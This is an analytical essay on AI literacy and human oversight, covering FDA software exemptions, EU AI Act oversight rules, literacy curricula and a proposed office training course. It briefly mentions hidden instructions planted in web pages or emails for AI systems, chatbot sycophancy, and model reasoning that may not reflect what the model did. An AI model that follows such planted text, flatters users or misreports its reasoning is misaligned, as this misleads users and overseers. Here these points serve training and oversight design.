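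Suppose a program compares a patient's record with a published guideline, recommends a drug and displays the relevant passage. A doctor can read the passage and decide whether it fits the patient. The imaginary dose-AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for reasons nobody can trace, so it would count as a device, and its maker would have to show the FDA that it was safe and effective. The doctor would then rely on the regulator's review of the evidence instead of checking the reasons for each dose. This fits Durán and Jongsma's view that reliability can justify trust in a system nobody can explain.

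The FDA's revised guidance on this software, issued in January 2026, recommends describing the algorithm's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the validation results. This is closer to a structural model than anything Article 4 requires of European office workers. Software for urgent decisions generally can't use the exemption, because the FDA recognises that a doctor in an emergency may have no time for a review. The FDA had earlier expected exempt software to offer several options. It now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions.

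LLMs make the condition harder to apply. A doctor who reads the guideline passage has a reason to accept the drug, regardless of how the LLM found it. But reading the passage won't tell the doctor whether the LLM overlooked an allergy on page 40 of the patient's record. To check, the doctor has to read the record, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

The condition also concerns what the software enables and how its maker intends doctors to use it, but the software's safety depends on what doctors actually do. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source, and even experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. A developer can avoid device review by adding an explanation that doctors can read, but busy doctors may not read it. Then neither the doctor nor the regulator has checked the recommendation. The exemption therefore makes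 most sense where checking a recommendation takes less time than the task itself, and where someone has measured whether doctors do the check.

### Can overseers do what the law expects?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies can then make things worse, because they give governments an excuse to adopt faulty systems and let them blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

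A simple calculation shows how an overseer can do harm. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those that the overseer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that the overseer wrongly reverses. If all errors matter equally, oversight reduces the total only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the overseer corrects 30% of wrong decisions and reverses 2% of right ones:

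| Per 1,000 decisions | A poor system | A good system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without oversight | 200 | 20 |
| Corrected by the overseer | 60 | 6 |
| Right decisions reversed | 16 | about 20 |
| Wrong with oversight | 156 | about 34 |

The same overseer improves the poor system and makes the good one worse. Article 14 gives overseers the power to reverse any output but doesn't set a standard for how well they must use that power.

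One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four, and the AI Act covers them unevenly:

| What the overseer needs | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| Enough power over the system and its effects | A way to overrule and stop it, and the authority to do so |
| Access to the relevant facts | Instructions, and help with interpreting outputs |
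| Self-control, such as being alert enough to act on a decision | Awareness of automation bias, and "necessary support" |
| Intentions that fit the role | Nothing explicit in Articles 14 or 26 |

The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment could see each command and had the power to refuse it, but they seem not to have paid enough attention. Making people aware of automation bias does little to fix that. Shorter shifts or fewer requests would probably help more, and a deployer could count these as "necessary support", though the Act doesn't specify this. Intentions can also be a problem, because an official whose manager counts completed cases has a reason to agree with the system, however well they understand it.

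The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But both see the same two faces and know what the system suggested, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. The Act allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities where the law treats a second check as disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those settings.

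Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. This is compatible with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, because an agency can test whether its overseers meet them. A benefits office could add 100 recommendations it knows are wrong to the normal workload, count how many the staff catch, and stop the rest before they affect anyone. It should also count how many correct recommendations the staff reverse. If they catch only 14 of the wrong ones, the office should change the work or the system before relying on them as a safeguard, even if they have completed their training.

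## What should non-experts be taught?

EU law requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy but lets them decide what to teach. Governments, universities and AI developers have published many suggestions. Most include something about how AI works, but only as a small part of a longer list.

### What current programmes teach

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026) is a non-binding framework for primary and secondary schools. It lists 19 competences, each at three levels and with suggested classroom activities. In February the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued voluntary guidance on training workers, *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework*, which gives 25 example topics. Anthropic's *AI Fluency* is an online course of 14 lessons for anyone who uses AI. Sorting the items by their main subject gives a rough comparison:

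| | OECD and European Union | U.S. Department of Labor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI works | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| How to use it | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Limits and checking | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Ethics, responsibility and social effects | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Introduction and overview | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 25 | 14 |
| How it tests learning | Classroom tasks, and PISA in 2029 | No set test | One final assessment |

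The sorting takes some judgement. For example, one school competence covers how a system is intended to work, whom it is for and what its limitations are. It is counted here under limits, but moving it to how AI works would raise that category's share only from 16% to 21%. The counts also don't show how much time a teacher would spend on each item.

The OECD, the Department of Labor and Anthropic do little to find out whether people's habits change. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will cover media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029, but it will compare school systems, so teachers won't be able to use it to judge whether a particular lesson worked. The Department of Labor advises programmes to check whether people are gaining practical skills but lets the programmes choose how. The final assessment for Anthropic's *AI Fluency* is optional on the company's own site.

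Penn State's *AI Literacy* gives technical knowledge more prominence by making it one of four dimensions, alongside ethics, critical evaluation and practical use. But the technical dimension includes what AI can and can't do, and the university doesn't expect every course to cover everything, so a course for its staff could leave out how AI works and still fit the framework.

Some of what these programmes teach about how AI works is questionable. In one school activity, pupils explain how AI tools produce outputs, "focussing on programmed processes rather than human qualities". This should discourage them from treating a chatbot as a person, but nobody programmed the steps an LLM takes to reach an answer. In a better activity, a pupil plays a robot that sorts rubbish by fixed rules and struggles with items the rules don't cover. The class then considers how a system could learn from examples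 instead.

The three outlines omit some facts that matter for today's assistants. None mentions that a web page or email can contain hidden instructions for an AI. Only the school framework mentions chatbots' tendency to agree with people, in an activity on whether "overly-agreeable responses" might be meant to keep users engaged. Anthropic's course teaches people to ask for the model's reasoning first and to look for problems in it. That can expose a bad step, but the outline doesn't mention Anthropic's own finding that such reasoning may not describe what the model did.

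### Use, mechanism or better products

The Department of Labor favours teaching workers by having them use AI on real tasks, which it says builds understanding. It says they need some vocabulary and a mental model, but not technical mastery. Google PAIR's *Explain the benefit, not the technology* similarly advises product designers to focus on what a product does for people, and to run user studies on what users need to know about how the system works and why that knowledge is useful to them.

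Those two questions would improve most courses. A trainer who can't say what people will do differently after learning about layers should probably leave layers out. But PAIR's advice is about presenting a product, and a company has more reason to explain the product's benefits than its risks. Learning through use also depends on feedback. Someone who never opens a reference the chatbot gives won't find out if it is false, however long they use the chatbot.

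The school framework puts more weight on how AI systems work. According to its German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD and European Union, 2026), AI literacy rests on a sound understanding of this, and merely interacting with the tools does not produce it. The approach is attractive because such knowledge plausibly lasts longer than tips about one product, but experiments on teaching people about LLMs have been too short to test this. Knowledge of how the systems work can also go out of date, as some of it did when chatbots gained web search.

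Others doubt that either kind of lesson will protect people. The November 2026 4TU.Ethics essay *I know very well, but all the same…* describes how Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary used ELIZA, a simple program he built in the 1960s to imitate a therapist. She had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. The essay accepts that people need to know a chatbot is a mechanism, but argues that this knowledge doesn't protect them, because the problem is often what they want.

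The anecdote is weaker evidence than it seems, because people also close the door to write in a diary without thinking that the diary understands them. But the general point is hard to dismiss. Someone who knows that a companion app is software and still spends every evening with it may not lack information. If so, changing the product is more likely to help than another lesson. The school framework has pupils look for "streak" counts that might be there to increase engagement, but a company could remove the counts.

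These views conflict less once it is clear which mistakes each is meant to prevent. An employee who pastes a client's file into a chatbot may not know where the text goes, and a short lesson can fix that. An employee who skips a check at the end of the day probably knows the check matters but wants to go home. Making the check quicker or moving the deadline would help more than a lesson. Better products can't prevent every mistake, though, because the software can't identify which figure in a report the client will act on.

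### A two-hour course for office workers

The course below teaches office workers only what should change how they act. Each test includes cases where caution is right and cases where it is wasteful, because otherwise someone could get full marks by refusing everything.

| Minutes | Activity | Behaviour it should change | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Judge ten chatbot answers, five of them wrong | None yet, since this gives a starting score | Repeat later with new answers |
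| 20 | Ask one question with search on, with search off and with a document attached | Find out what an answer is based on before relying on it | Turn search off without notice in some practice tasks, and count who checks the references in each kind |
| 30 | Check answers by opening the source, finding the passage or redoing the sum | Check the details that matter and keep those that hold up | Mix right and wrong answers, and count wrong ones accepted and right ones rejected |
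| 15 | Rewrite vague or leading requests | Supply missing facts and don't reveal the answer hoped for | Offer good and bad requests, and count bad ones sent and good ones rewritten |
| 20 | Choose an assistant's data and permissions for three jobs | Leave out needless private details, and don't combine private data, outside text and a way to send information out | Set new jobs, and count unsafe set-ups and safe ones refused |
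| 15 | Sort tasks into those for the chatbot and those for a person | Stop when nobody can check an important answer | Mix suitable and unsuitable tasks, and count mistakes in both directions |

The trainer spends about 20 minutes on how the system works, without covering neurons or layers. The trainer explains that the model receives requests, search results and emails as one text. Participants then change the inputs and see how the answers change.

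The checking exercise should use material that people know. In the school framework, pupils compare AI recommendations for restaurants in their home town with other sources, then judge from experience whether a visitor would like the restaurants. An office could use its own opening hours, products and past reports. People would catch some errors from memory and others only by looking up the facts, which would show them how far they can trust their own knowledge.

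The design of the office course borrows from the French school workshop, where pupils practised on subjects different from those in the later test. Their good test results suggested that they had learned a habit rather than the answers to particular exercises. But Clerc and colleagues left out sycophancy, deciding when not to use AI, and checking facts against outside sources, so there is less evidence for those parts of the office course. An employer should treat the whole course as a trial.

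### Finding out whether it worked

A questionnaire at the end of the afternoon won't show much. In the French study, pupils' reports about their use of AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they did. The main test should come about two weeks later and include ten right and ten wrong answers, with search and the office's files available.

A test with ten planted errors is too short to judge one person. If the pass mark is eight, an employee who catches 90% of errors in the long run will pass about 93% of the time, but one who catches 70% will still pass about 38% of the time. With 40 errors and the same 80% pass mark, those pass rates become about 98% and 11%. The short test is better for judging the course than for judging one person, since luck largely averages out over a whole department.

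People may also improve because they have seen the test before. An employer can account for this by randomly assigning half the staff to take the course this month and the other half next month, and testing everyone in between. The scores of the half still waiting show what would have happened without the course.

Even a good score may overstate how well people catch errors in ordinary work. People have good reason to look closely when they know they are being tested and half the answers are wrong. On the job, errors may be rare and people may be rushed. Planting occasional errors in real work would be a fairer test, if staff have agreed to it.

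### When someone has to answer for the decision

The European think tank interface writes in a 2026 policy brief on workplace training that employers need to connect AI literacy to how people use AI, how much responsibility they have and what could go wrong. An office worker who drafts newsletters and a benefits officer who refuses claims might use the same LLM, but they shouldn't take the same course.

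The benefits officer needs the two hours and then practice with the particular system on cases like the ones they handle. They should know how often it wrongly recommends refusal and how often it wrongly recommends payment, not just its overall accuracy. They should also know what information the system doesn't have, such as a letter that arrived yesterday. It is useful for officers to practice writing down the reasons for a decision without mentioning the AI's recommendation, because an officer who can't do that has probably not made the decision themselves.

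The 40-error test is worth the effort for this group. The cases should come from their own field and include correct recommendations that look odd. If people do badly, the cause may be their workload rather than their training. The Department of Labor recommends separate preparation for managers. Here, that preparation should cover how many decisions an officer can properly check in a day.

### How often to repeat it

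The Department of Labor observes that new AI capabilities appear every few months, so training can't be a fixed curriculum. It recommends regular updates and units that trainers can replace separately, but doesn't specify how often to update the training.

Repeating a whole course at a single interval would suit some parts badly. Instructions for a particular menu can become outdated with the next software update. The lesson that a model receives emails and requests as one stream of text has stayed accurate for much longer. People can also forget to check sources even if the software stays the same.

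It seems sensible for the office to repeat a 20-minute test every six months, and whenever it changes its model or gives an assistant new permissions. It would then reteach only what people got wrong. Six months is a guess, which the office can adjust once it sees how quickly scores fall. Professionals should practise on a new version before they use it for real decisions.

### What the training costs

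For 1,000 employees, the two-hour course and two 20-minute tests a year would take about 2,670 working hours in the first year. If a serious error takes eight hours to fix, the training would have to prevent about 333 errors, or one for every three employees, to save as much time as it takes. Preventing fewer could still be worthwhile if some of them would have harmed a customer. Anthropic's course, *AI Fluency*, would take about 3,880 hours, based on the length of 233 minutes in Stanford University IT's listing.

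Checking answers after the training may take far more time than the course and tests. If each employee checks five more answers a week at three minutes each, they will spend about 11.5 hours on it over a 46-week working year, more than four times as long as the course and tests. This is a strong reason to teach people which answers need checking. A course that only made everyone more suspicious could use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

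Training can also make people too confident, as the video on how LLMs generate text may have done. A certificate could add to this overconfidence if it shows only that someone finished the lessons. Employers could delay the certificate until after the second test and show people the errors they missed. Nobody has tested whether this keeps confidence in line with ability, but it gives people some evidence of how well they can spot errors.

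Employees inevitably have to trust the IT department, outside assessors or the developer about whatever a short course leaves out, but it matters who writes the course. Stanford describes Anthropic's course as "vendor-neutral". The company knows a lot about how its models fail, but it also earns money when people use them. An employer that adopts a developer's course should at least write its own lesson on what to keep out of the chatbot, since the developer doesn't know which of the office's files are confidential.
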